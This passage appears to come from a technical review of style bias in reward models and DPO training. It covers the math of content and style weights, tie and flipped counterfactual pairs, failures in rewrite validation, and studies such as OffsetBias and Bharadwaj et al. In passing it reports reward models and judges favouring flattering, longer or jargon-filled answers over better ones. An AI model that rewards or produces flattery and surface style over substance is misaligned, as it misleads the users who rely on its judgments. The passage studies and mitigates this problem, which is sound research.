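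The reward model therefore keeps a weight on style only if chosen answers are more formatted than their content accounts for, as they are by 0.18 in the example. This is likely in real preference data, because annotators may like formatting and because a reward model that measures content poorly relies on style instead, as in the earlier toy model of content and length. Moya and colleagues build a similar difficulty into their neural-network experiment by making the content and style features noisy measurements of a hidden quality.

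A reward model can also gain some style weight temporarily. The first training step moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so it gives style some weight even in a dataset where the final style weight would be zero. In a simulation with annotators who judged by content alone, Moya and colleagues saw the style weights overshoot the predicted values and then drift down, but the weights were still above those values after 15,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to leads growing too large for the approximation. Slow unlearning of an early shortcut would also be consistent with the results, and in that case stopping training early would leave part of the shortcut in the model.

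### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are properties of the source of the pairs. Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same annotators and language models gives a more precise estimate of the same averages, and so of the same style weight of 0.40. Moya and colleagues prove a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible model when it is applied to data with different statistics. One part of the bound is due to estimation and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. The other part is due to the shift in statistics and doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

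The harm from the style weight depends on where the model is used. In the example, the better answer's average lead on training data is $0.68\times0.4 + 0.40\times0.3 = 0.39$. If formatting no longer correlates with answer quality, the lead falls to 0.27. If formatting correlates equally strongly with the worse answer, the lead falls to 0.15. If the correlation is the same as in training, the style weight helps a little, so accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source is a poor test for it.

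The neural-network experiment shows the same plateau in a nonlinear setting. The researchers passed the content and style features through a fixed random network, so the scoring model had no direct access to either, and trained the model on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs. Its accuracy on test pairs with the style correlation reversed stayed at about 25%, well below chance, regardless of the number of training pairs.

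### What each kind of pair does to the weights

Added pairs contribute their own differences to $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. In the table, an amount of 1 means as many added pairs as original ones. Dividing the sums by the new total is unnecessary because it would scale both sides of the equation equally. Each constructed pair differs by one unit in the feature its builder changed. The last two columns, computed from unrounded weights, give the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's, first when only the correct answer is formatted and then when only the wrong answer is.

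| Pairs added | Amount | Content weight | Style weight | Lead, correct answer formatted | Lead, wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| Ties | 1 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Content pairs | 1 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Flipped pairs | 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Flipped pairs | 0.6 | 1.22 | −0.15 | 1.08 | 1.37 |

A tie with a random label has a style difference of +1 half the time and −1 the other half. On average it adds nothing to $\mu_s$, but it adds 1 to $\Sigma_{ss}$, so it increases the denominator of the style weight without changing the numerator. Random labels can have this effect because a score gap raises the loss more when the label disagrees with it than it lowers the loss when the label agrees. If a reward model scores the formatted answer 3 points higher, its average loss over the two possible labels is 1.55.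 Equal scores give the minimum average loss, 0.69.

Adding ties therefore shrinks the style weight, but never to zero. With $w$ ties per original pair, the style weight in the example is $0.36/(0.91+w)$, so reducing it to a tenth of its original size would take about eight times as many ties as original pairs. The content weight rises towards 0.80, the value it would have if the model had no style feature. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. As the share of ties grew, the distance between the content weights and their values in a model without style features fell to about a fifth of its original size.

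Content pairs double the content weight. They also lower the style weight to 0.19, although they contain no style difference. When style is correlated with correctness, a larger content weight leaves less for style to explain. This indirect effect depends on the correlation, so with $\Sigma_{cs}=0$ the style weight would be 0.60 both before and after adding content pairs.

Flipped pairs have a content difference of +1 and a style difference of −1, so adding them directly reduces $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_{cs}$. At an amount of 0.3 both reach zero, and so does the style weight. This takes far fewer pairs than ties, but adding more flipped pairs pushes the weight below zero. At 0.6 it is −0.15, so the reward model penalises formatting. As the number of flipped pairs grows, the weight approaches −0.46.

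The right dose also depends on averages that a developer rarely knows. If the original style difference were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the dose that gives exactly zero in the table would give −0.15. Overcorrection is also easy to miss, because from the first row of the table to the last, the lead on comparisons where the correct answer is formatted stays at 1.08 and the lead on the hard comparisons keeps improving. A model is overcorrected if it does better when the wrong answer has the attractive style. On RM-Bench, this would appear as a Hard score above the Easy score.

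Ties pull the style weight towards zero from either side, so they work well alongside flipped pairs. Adding ties in an amount of 1 to the overdosed mixture in the last row moves the style weight from −0.15 to −0.09. But zero is the right target only when style has no value. If careful readers would choose the formatted version 60% of the time, the accurate bonus is 0.41, so the original weight of 0.40 was about right and the ties have halved it. This is also overcorrection, even though the weight stays positive.

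### Where the approximation gives out

The straight line is within 0.02 of the true value of $\sigma$ for leads up to 1, and within 0.12 for leads up to 2. The leads in the table are near the edge of that range, and a trained reward model easily produces leads of several points. Moya and colleagues handle larger leads with a correction factor. The approximation assumes that the loss has a curvature of 1/4 everywhere, but at a lead of 3 the true value is about 0.045. Rescaling the weights by the ratio of assumed to actual average curvature restored agreement with their simulations. The correction enlarges all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between content and style. Computing it requires the leads of a trained model, so it is more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one.

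The straight-line approximation also misrepresents when a pair stops pushing the scores apart. Under the approximation, a pair with a fixed label stops pushing at a lead of 2 and pulls back beyond that. Under the real loss, it never pulls back, and at a lead of 3 it still pushes with a strength of 0.05. Flipped pairs therefore have no stopping point of their own, and how far they overshoot depends on the opposing push from ordinary pairs. A balanced tie does have a stopping point, because its loss is lowest at equal scores however large the other leads become.

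A larger gap between this theory and practice is that a real reward model learns its features during training. A linear model has one weight for formatting, so training on a tie between two answers to an arithmetic problem also reduces the formatting bonus for recipes. A neural network could learn to ignore formatting only in arithmetic. Even in the linear model, a tie directly affects only the weights for styles in which its two answers differ, so ties that vary length do not directly reduce a weight on lists.

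### Tie training, proved and tested

Moya and colleagues state the effect of ties as a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and $1-\alpha$ the share of ties. If every style feature has mean squared difference $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties, without correlation among the styles, then

$$\frac{\|\theta_s \text{ with ties}\|}{\|\theta_s \text{ without}\|} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

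In the worked example, half the pairs are ties and both variances are 1, so the bound is 0.5. The actual ratio is 0.48. The bound falls as the variance of the style contrast in the ties increases. If that variance is five times the usual value, the style weight falls to at most 64% of its former size with 10% ties, and to at most 17% with 50% ties. A simulation with five content features, five style features and 8,000 pairs followed this curve closely.

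When there are several styles, the proof also has to assume that the ties don't amplify the force behind the style weights through the correlations. This can't happen with a single style, because ties change only the denominator. The ties don't have to be exact. In another simulation, the two answers in a tie also differed slightly in content, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for style, and the style weights still shrank as predicted.

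In the neural-network experiment, replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit was small with few training pairs, when most of the error is ordinary estimation error, and grew with dataset size.

Moya and colleagues tested a language model on the hotel task, using DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to recommend one of two hotels. In training, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and other attributes that had no effect on their value. Accuracy on similar test pairs was 92% with or without ties in training. Ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant attributes were uncorrelated with value, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. It is puzzling that the tie-trained model did better with a reversed correlation than with none, because a model that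 still gave those attributes any positive weight should do worst when the correlation is reversed. A single style weight cannot produce that pattern on otherwise identical pairs, so the linear account is at best a rough guide to what the language model learnt.

### Labels that cancel the bias

Random labels leave the original tilt $\mu_s$ in place and dilute its effect. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) chose labels that cancel the tilt. They wanted to help a language model recall facts from its training documents. Their pairs use a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer to the same question as the rejected one. On a reading-comprehension task, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Standard DPO would train the model against all of these answers, including the correct facts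 in them.

Yamamoto and Kawahara used a judge model to find the pairs without a real factual error, and reversed their labels so that the model's own answer is preferred. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual error, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. With $p = 1/3$ the weight is one half, so the two thirds of pairs that are reversed offset the remaining third, and the average push on style is zero when training begins. In the main run, accuracy on questions about the documents peaked at 59.2%, up from 56.2% before this training, while standard DPO gained less than 0.6 points under any setting they tried. When they left the correct answers out of training, so that no labels were reversed, accuracy was 55.8%. Peak accuracy averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

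The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. In the worked example, adding ties that all favour the plain answer, in an amount of 0.3, brings $\mu_s$ to zero. But style and content are still correlated, so training settles at a style weight of −0.20. An amount of 0.18 would have brought that weight to zero. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge this leakage and rely on short training to limit it. They did not run a version with random labels, so there is no direct comparison. In theory, calibrated labels can remove the bias at once but can also correct by the wrong amount, while random labels work more slowly but need no calibration.

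### Which ties to add

If ties are slow, it makes sense to pick the ones that do the most. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, derive the effect of a single tie. Let $d_j$ be the style difference between the two answers in tie $j$, and $m_j$ the lead that a model trained on ordinary pairs gives to one of them. With both orderings of the tie counted equally, the gradient of its loss is

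$$\tfrac12 \tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right) d_j$$

for $\beta=1$. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. For small leads the push grows in proportion to the lead, and for large ones it levels off.

To turn the push into a prediction, they define the model's reliance on style, $E$, as the average squared part of its score gaps that comes from style. Adding tie $j$ to $N$ ordinary pairs lowers $E$ by approximately

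$$A_j = \frac{1}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle.$$

The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the style weights once the content weights have readjusted. The inner product measures whether adding the tie reduces the reliance on style. When several styles are correlated, it can have the wrong sign, and the tie then increases that reliance. The researchers checked the formula by adding 500 ties one at a time to a log-linear model's training data and retraining the model after each. The predictions were off by 4.2% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of the ties.

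As long as the ties carry little total weight, their effects add up, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the largest $A_j$. Calculating $A_j$ for a language model takes a lot of compute and requires knowing which features are spurious. A rule that takes less compute is to score both answers in each pair and keep the ties with the largest score gaps $|m_j|$. If the style differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a score gap of 2 should then have about 19 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.4.

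Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two controlled tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new version of the hotel task, a tie pairs a hotel's profile with a copy in which seven irrelevant fields come from another hotel. In the emoji task, each pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, and the researchers inserted up to eight blue diamonds into each answer. The safe answer nearly always had more diamonds in training and fewer in the test. A tie pairs the safe answer with a copy that has no diamonds.

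| Accuracy with 500 ties | Random ties | Largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

Without ties, the model got 30.5% of the reversed hotel pairs right. The tests with the correlation removed check for overcorrection. A model that had learnt to give lower scores for diamonds would do well when the unsafe answers have more of them, but that penalty would only add noise when the diamonds are random. Accuracy rose on both the reversed and the random tests, so the ties appear to have weakened the shortcut without simply reversing it. On the emoji task, adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the diamonds did predict the label there. Accuracy on the corresponding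 hotel pairs didn't fall.

A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same ranking, with 62.6% against 27.2% on reversed hotel pairs and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis. All of these language models were trained with DPO. The only reward model in Moya and colleagues' later study is a small network trained on synthetic features. It did better with 500 selected ties than with 1,500 random ones. The evidence is therefore indirect for reward models that take text as input.

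One result suggests that including ties from the start of training is safer than adding them later. Training a new model on the ordinary pairs and all the ties together reduced the average squared score gap on held-out hotel ties from 27.4 to 0.5. When the model already trained on ordinary pairs was trained further on the same mixture, its accuracy on the reversed pairs improved, but its average squared gap rose to 32.8, so it was still sensitive to the irrelevant fields.

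Both tasks also make perfect ties easy to produce, because deleting a diamond cannot change what an answer says. If a rewrite of ordinary prose drops a fact or introduces an error, a good reward model will rightly score the two versions differently, and selecting the pairs with the largest gaps will favour these faulty pairs. Checking the rewrites first therefore matters more the better the selection works on clean ties.

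## How can one tell that a rewrite changed only the style or only the content?

One has to read a pair closely to be sure that only the style or only the content changed. Language models write most of these pairs because dataset builders need thousands of them, and a model told to add bullet points will sometimes also add a fact, drop one or correct a mistake. The builders assign the labels in advance, assuming the model followed its instructions, whereas in ordinary preference data a person or an AI judge has at least compared the two answers. If the model didn't follow its instructions, the label may be wrong, with no sign of the error in the training data.

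### What one bad rewrite teaches

Each kind of pair for "What is 17 × 6?" fails in a different way. CP and CF are the plain and formatted versions of the correct answer, and WP and WF are the plain and formatted versions of the wrong answer.

| Intended pair | Slip by the rewriting model | Resulting pair | Lesson for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped: CP over WF | Corrects 108 to 102 while adding bullets | CP over CF | Formatting lowers the score |
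| Tie: CF against CP | Turns 102 into 120 while removing bullets | CF against a plain wrong answer | Right and wrong answers deserve equal scores |
| Content: CP over WP | Adds bullets while correcting the sum | CF over WP | Correctness or formatting wins, as in ordinary data |

Suppose the reward model is already good, giving 4 points for correctness and none for formatting. On a sound flipped pair, the correct answer leads by 4, so training pushes with a strength of only 0.018. On the faulty pair, the two answers score the same, so training pushes with a strength of 0.5, about 28 times as hard. That whole push goes into penalising formatting. If 3.5% of the flipped pairs are faulty in this way, their combined push on the formatting score is as strong as that of all the sound pairs.

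The faulty tie is about as harmful. Sound ties don't push this reward model in any direction, but the faulty one pushes it towards ignoring correctness with a strength of 0.48. The faulty content pair does little damage because it is just another ordinary pair. Error rates of a few per cent can therefore matter, and they matter more as the reward model improves.

### Rewriting twice

Some side effects of rewriting are systematic. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects typos nearly every time it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. They wanted to measure how strongly a reward model reacts to a property such as sentiment or length. The obvious method is to have a language model change that property and then compare the scores of the original and the rewrite, but this comparison includes the effect of the corrected typos. They use two rewrites instead:

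1. The language model rewrites the answer $y$ to change the property, say from negative to positive, which gives $y'$.
2. It rewrites $y'$ back to negative, which gives $y''$.
3. The researchers compare the scores of $y'$ and $y''$ and ignore the original.

Both texts now have clean spelling, so spelling no longer affects the difference. To make this precise, let $W$ be the property, $Z$ everything that rewriting leaves alone and $\xi$ everything that it may disturb. If the score is a sum $R_{W,Z} + R_\xi$, then

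$$R(y') - R(y'') = \big[R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z)\big] + \big[R_\xi(\xi') - R_\xi(\xi'')\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the property. The second bracket averages to zero if the side effects follow the same distribution in both directions. The proof therefore assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score without interacting with the rest of the answer.

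Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the share of misspelt words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

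An average is enough for measurement, but training uses each pair separately, and the second bracket will rarely be exactly zero for a given pair. Small random deviations from zero are probably tolerable, as they were in the simulation of inexact ties by Moya and colleagues. Side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite are a bigger problem, because they don't cancel even on average. Length is a likely source of these, since lengthening an answer tends to add material and shortening it tends to remove some.

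Two samples that Reber and colleagues print show when a second rewrite can separate tone from content and when it cannot. In the first, the original reply asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. Told to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o replaced it with an explanation of the service called TaskRabbit, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The rewrite back to a negative tone kept the explanation and scored 0.094. More than half of the apparent effect of tone had therefore come from answering the question, and comparing the two rewrites removes that part. In the other sample, GPT-4o made a reply negative by changing what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 when the reply was rewritten back. The facts and the tone changed together in both directions, so the method cannot separate them.

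The second rewrite also tests the rewriting. If the rewrites changed only the property, $y''$ should score about the same as $y$. Reber and colleagues found that the distribution of scores had shifted on a set of assistant dialogues. But this test detects only changes that affect the reward model's score, and these reward models often miss factual errors.

### Sorting pairs with a classifier

Kim and colleagues check length and content separately. For length, they sort answers into five bins, with upper limits of 41, 98, 204, 377 and 5,220 tokens, and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. Two such answers can still differ in length by a factor of two in the middle bin and more than ten in the last, though only about 5.6% of answers exceed 512 tokens.

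The content check used a classifier trained to estimate the probability that two answers have the same meaning, with a cut-off of 0.5. It kept about 472,000 of the 474,000 pairs that were meant to preserve content (99.6%) and 466,000 of the 471,000 that were meant to change it (98.9%).

These figures are weak evidence about the quality of the rewrites, because the classifier's training labels came from the rewriting instructions. Pairs counted as equivalent if the instruction was to keep the content, and as different if it was to change it. Nobody marked the rewrites that had failed, so the classifier had no labelled failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues then used it to filter the same collection of pairs. It may not even have needed to compare meanings, because the pairs labelled equivalent differ in length and the others mostly don't, so length alone could separate them fairly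 well.

The high retention rate therefore shows that the two sets of instructions produce recognisably different pairs, but many rewrites could still have failed. If one in twenty of the supposedly content-preserving rewrites had lost or changed a fact, about 24,000 pairs would be faulty, and the filter removed only 2,000. The classifier also takes the prompt and both answers as one input, truncated to 512 tokens. When both answers are long, this limit cuts off part of the text, quite possibly the end, where the result of a calculation usually appears.

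Another problem is that the classifier checks only whether the content changed, while the training label marks it as worse. One of the instructions for producing worse content is to elaborate. In an example about the singer Billy Joel, the elaborated answer adds the titles of two hit songs, yet it would be labeled as the worse answer.

Kim and colleagues then select the rewrites meant to preserve content that reverse a reward model's preference, and treat the reversal as evidence of length bias. But if shortening an answer removes its best point, a good reward model should reverse its preference too. The researchers diagnosed length bias in 47% of their original pairs, and an unknown part of that figure may come from faulty rewrites.

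### Rules for words and numbers

*DynaCF* edits answers with fixed rules instead of rewriting them freely. The rules strip headings, bullets and emphasis, delete filler and repeated sentences, and replace flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral ones. An edited answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for maths. Maths and code edits must also keep every number. If no edited version passes, the original pair stays in training with its full weight. *DynaCF* doesn't report the share of edits that pass.

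For 17 × 6, the number rule would catch the slips in the first two rows of the table, because 102 or 108 would be missing. It would not catch a "not" added before 102, which leaves every number in place and 16 of 17 words in common. Fixed rules are unlikely to add a "not", so this crude test works better for checking their rewrites than for checking a language model's. They are more likely to delete something that matters. In chat, the 55% threshold allows an edit to remove nearly half of an answer, which could include a warning or an exception.

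*DynaCF* notes that its edits may occasionally alter useful information. It uses the edited answers only to measure how much a verdict depends on style, and gives style-dependent pairs less weight. A faulty edit can therefore make one pair count for less, but it doesn't add a false label. When the researchers also trained directly on the edited pairs, the average score over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4, and to 73.8 with a larger weight on those pairs. Faulty edits are one possible reason, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

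### Checking the label

The label of a flipped pair is correct as long as the chosen answer is still the better one, so requiring the texts to be similar is stricter than necessary. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe the features that a reward model rewards, pick out those unrelated to quality, and rewrite rejected answers to display them. They keep a pair only if the rewritten answer displays the feature and the chosen answer is still better in substance.

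This check would remove the flipped pair in which 108 had become 102. It would rightly keep a pair in which adding bullets had removed another fact from the wrong answer, because the label is still true. However, the judge must not have the bias being repaired. A judge that gave formatting more credit than correctness would throw out CP over WF, exactly the pair that the reward model needs. A correct ranking is also not enough for a tie pair, where the two answers have to be equally good.

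Srivastava and colleagues check whether each rewrite changed the attribute it targeted, such as accuracy or conciseness. Before that check, they instruct the rewriting model to confirm that it left every other attribute the same. In their example of the table on global warming, nine of the ten rewrites pass. The one that fails was meant to be more concise but also lost the table's header row.

One of the nine rewrites that passed was meant only to make the answer wordier, but it also introduced an error. It keeps the original's statement that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then contradicts it by adding that without trees the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". The label is still correct because the original is better than the rewrite. But the pair now differs in accuracy as well as conciseness, so it can't teach the reward model about conciseness alone.

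### Filters for difficulty

To focus training on informative examples, Srivastava and colleagues also keep only the pairs that a baseline reward model, trained only on the original data, gets wrong or is unsure about. This filter does not test validity. If $p$ is the probability that the baseline assigns to the labelled winner, a pair stays when $1-p > 0.2$. A tie stays when the baseline's probability differs from 0.5 by more than 0.2.

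This filter favours faulty pairs, as does choosing ties by their score gaps. A competent baseline would give CP a high probability of beating WF, so the filter would drop the sound flipped pair. The baseline would give CP no more than an even chance of beating CF, so the filter would keep the faulty pair.

The size of this effect depends on how much the filter discards. Srivastava and colleagues generated about 20 constructed pairs for every original one and kept about 2.5, or one in eight. They report this figure for the validity check and the difficulty filter together, so the pass rate of the validity check alone is unknown. In the worst case, where every faulty pair survives, keeping one pair in eight would raise a fault rate of 5% to 40%.

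### Errors that pass, and who has looked for them

Some errors would probably pass all of these checks. For example, RM-Bench's false sentence about Schrödinger's cat differs from the true one by a single word, with no numbers changed, and it scored almost the same. A judge with accurate physics knowledge would flag the error, but a judge from the same family as the rewriting model may well have the same gaps. Content checks also miss a loss of usefulness, such as when a rewrite removes the numbered steps from a repair manual.

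Another kind of error can't be seen in any single pair. For their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer and left the winner unchanged, and He and colleagues also rewrote only the loser. Any regular feature of the rewriting model's output, such as tidy punctuation, is then associated with losing, and the reward model could learn to penalise it. The pairs of Srivastava and colleagues are less prone to this, because their rewritten answers win when improved and lose when degraded. Passing both answers through the rewriting model would also help. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their test pairs, using the double rewrite, but not for their training pairs.

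The direct way to find such errors is to have people read a sample, and Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to doing so. For each of their five features, three people judged each of 100 test pairs. Excluding ties and fully split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per feature with a clear winner, which is a lot for answers that should differ mainly in presentation. The readers were asked which answer was better, so their votes can't show whether presentation mattered to them or the content had changed too. For vagueness, the content changed by design, since the instruction asked for more aspects of the topic "without providing enough detail about them". Nobody judged the training pairs this way, and the four-stage pipeline that produced them doesn't include a validity check.

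Reber and colleagues judged the rewrites by reading them themselves. They say that rewrite quality "has no ground truth" and is ultimately subjective, though they found it fairly easy to judge.

A proper audit of 300 random training pairs might cost only a few hundred dollars for a single reading, given that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid readers $1 per submission. Readers would have to check whether either version states something that the other omits or contradicts, and technical answers would need expert readers. If they found no faults in the 300 pairs, the builder could be 95% confident that the true fault rate was below 1%. Ten faults would give an estimate of 3.3%, close to the rate at which the faulty flipped pairs in the arithmetic example had as much effect on the formatting score as all the sound ones.

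## What happens when the losing answer is given the favoured style?

A flipped pair keeps the better answer plain and gives the worse answer a style that the reward model scores highly. In the most detailed study of such pairs, training on them reduced reward models' preference for all five styles tested, but increased their agreement with people for only three. Agreement fell for the other two, one of which was formatting. The reward models had preferred lists about as much as people do, so there was little excess preference to remove.

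### Errors in polished answers

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) mainly studied judge models, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. They ran several judges on existing benchmarks, guessed what had caused the errors, and kept a guess only if most of the judges also chose wrongly on further examples of the same kind. This left six types of bias, for which they collected 80 test cases called EvalBiasBench. Only two of the six, length and concreteness, concern style, while in the other four the wrong answer is based on a misreading of the request.

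For training data, they first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a chosen bias. It struggled to do this at the right level of difficulty. Asking for a chosen kind of error worked better, and they left GPT-4's usual manner to supply the attractive style. They used two recipes:

- Off-topic answers (3,062 pairs). GPT-4 writes a request that resembles the original but asks for something else. A request about the causes of the First World War might become one about the Second. GPT-4 answers the altered request, and a weaker model or an existing reference answers the original one. The weaker answer wins because it is on topic.
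- Erroneous answers (5,442 pairs). GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a convincing answer with a planted fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The prompt's example is a fluent description of the kookaburra that makes it a native of Korea. An existing reference answer wins.

GPT-4 then checked that the wrong answers really were wrong, and the researchers dropped pairs that two judges already got right. The two steps removed about 60% of what they had generated.

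These pairs are less tightly controlled than the flipped pairs in later work, because the two answers are separate texts rather than versions of the same text. GPT-4 wrote most of the losing answers, while various models wrote the winning ones. A reward model could therefore reduce its training loss by learning to score GPT-4's style lower, and Park and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why the data works.

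They also used the pairs to try to improve an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. They trained a second reward model on the new pairs plus some of the original data, then merged its weights with those of the original, because training the original on new data risked erasing what it had already learned. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. The largest gain was on the Chat Hard section, from 65.1% to 80.7%.

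That gain probably overstates how much the training repaired the judge. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar, a benchmark of misleading answers, and Park and colleagues took their method for making off-topic pairs from LLMBar's creators. When they trained the judge without those pairs, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar but by less than half a point on two other benchmarks. The off-topic pairs mainly taught the judge to handle off-topic answers.

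EvalBiasBench gives a finer view of what the reward model gained and lost.

| Bias type | What makes the wrong answer attractive | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It is longer | 7 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Concreteness | It has citations, figures or technical terms | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Empty reference | It invents material that the user forgot to supply | 7 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
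| Content continuation | It continues the user's text and ignores the instruction | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Nested instruction | It answers a question inside the user's text | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Familiar knowledge | It repeats something well known | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The improvement on length is large, even for so few cases. The fall on familiar knowledge is harder to interpret. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of this type in which a user asks what "I just kept the ice there" means. The wrong answer explains the familiar idiom of breaking the ice, which means the opposite. They argue that a judge that picks this answer has misunderstood the sentence and is not showing a bias. If so, the reward model lost some understanding while it was losing its preference for length, though a change of four cases may be chance.

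Accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary Chat section also fell, from 99.4% to 97.2%, or about eight more mistakes in 358 comparisons. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counter-examples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and advise using their own only alongside other preference data.

### Measuring a bias against people's choices

Developers followed that advice. The Skywork collection includes the OffsetBias pairs, and the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied had all been trained on it. Any biases they found had therefore persisted despite earlier training on flipped data.

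In each of their test pairs, one version of an answer exaggerates length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and the other plays it down. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward model's score for the exaggerated version of pair $i$ minus its score for the other, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the three human readers preferred the exaggerated version and 0 if not. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

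Skew is how often the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher. The right value is the rate at which people prefer that version, not 0% or 50%, and the skew gap is the difference between the two rates. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the majority of readers favour different responses in a pair. A reward model could have a skew gap of zero and still differ from people often, if it favoured lists as frequently as they do but on different prompts.

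Before any repair, the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. For structure, the reward models' rate of 89.5% matched the human rate. Across the five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4% and the skew gap averaged 20.5 points.

Two of the human baselines are weaker than the others. The vagueness test used questions about research on language processing, which need expert readers, so three of the researchers, who knew what the study was looking for, judged those pairs. In the flattery test, people preferred the agreeable version about half the time, and it is debatable whether a developer should want a reward model to match that rate.

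### Training on flipped pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their training data from pairs in the Skywork collection in which neither answer showed the target feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to show it and left the chosen answer unchanged, so the chosen answer remained free of the feature. This selection rule is hard to apply to length, because they labelled the longer answer in any pair as biased, which means nearly every pair contains a biased answer.

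The sets were small, with 1,000 flipped pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for flattery. To limit the shift away from normal data, the researchers added 250 ordinary pairs to the structure and jargon sets only. These pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two answers, and showed the relevant feature about as often as the original training data did. The researchers then trained each reward model further on one feature at a time.

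Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average skew gap fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, though these averages combine very different results. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Change in $o$ (too fond of the style) | Change in $u$ (not fond enough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −26.3 | +3.5 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −21.5 | +4.4 |
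| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +5.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −2.7 | +7.4 |

The last two columns follow from the other two. Let $o$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the exaggerated version and people pick the other, and $u$ the share with the reverse pattern. Miscalibration is $o+u$, and skew minus the human rate is $o-u$. The human votes stayed the same, so the published changes in miscalibration and skew determine the changes in $o$ and $u$.

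For every feature, training removed some errors caused by overvaluing the style and created some caused by undervaluing it. The new errors were similar across features, at 3.5 to 7.4 points, while the errors removed ranged from 2.1 to 26.3 points. The benefit therefore depended almost entirely on how many overvaluing errors there were to remove, and vagueness and jargon had many. Length also had a large skew gap, but new errors on pairs where people preferred the longer answer offset over a third of the improvement.

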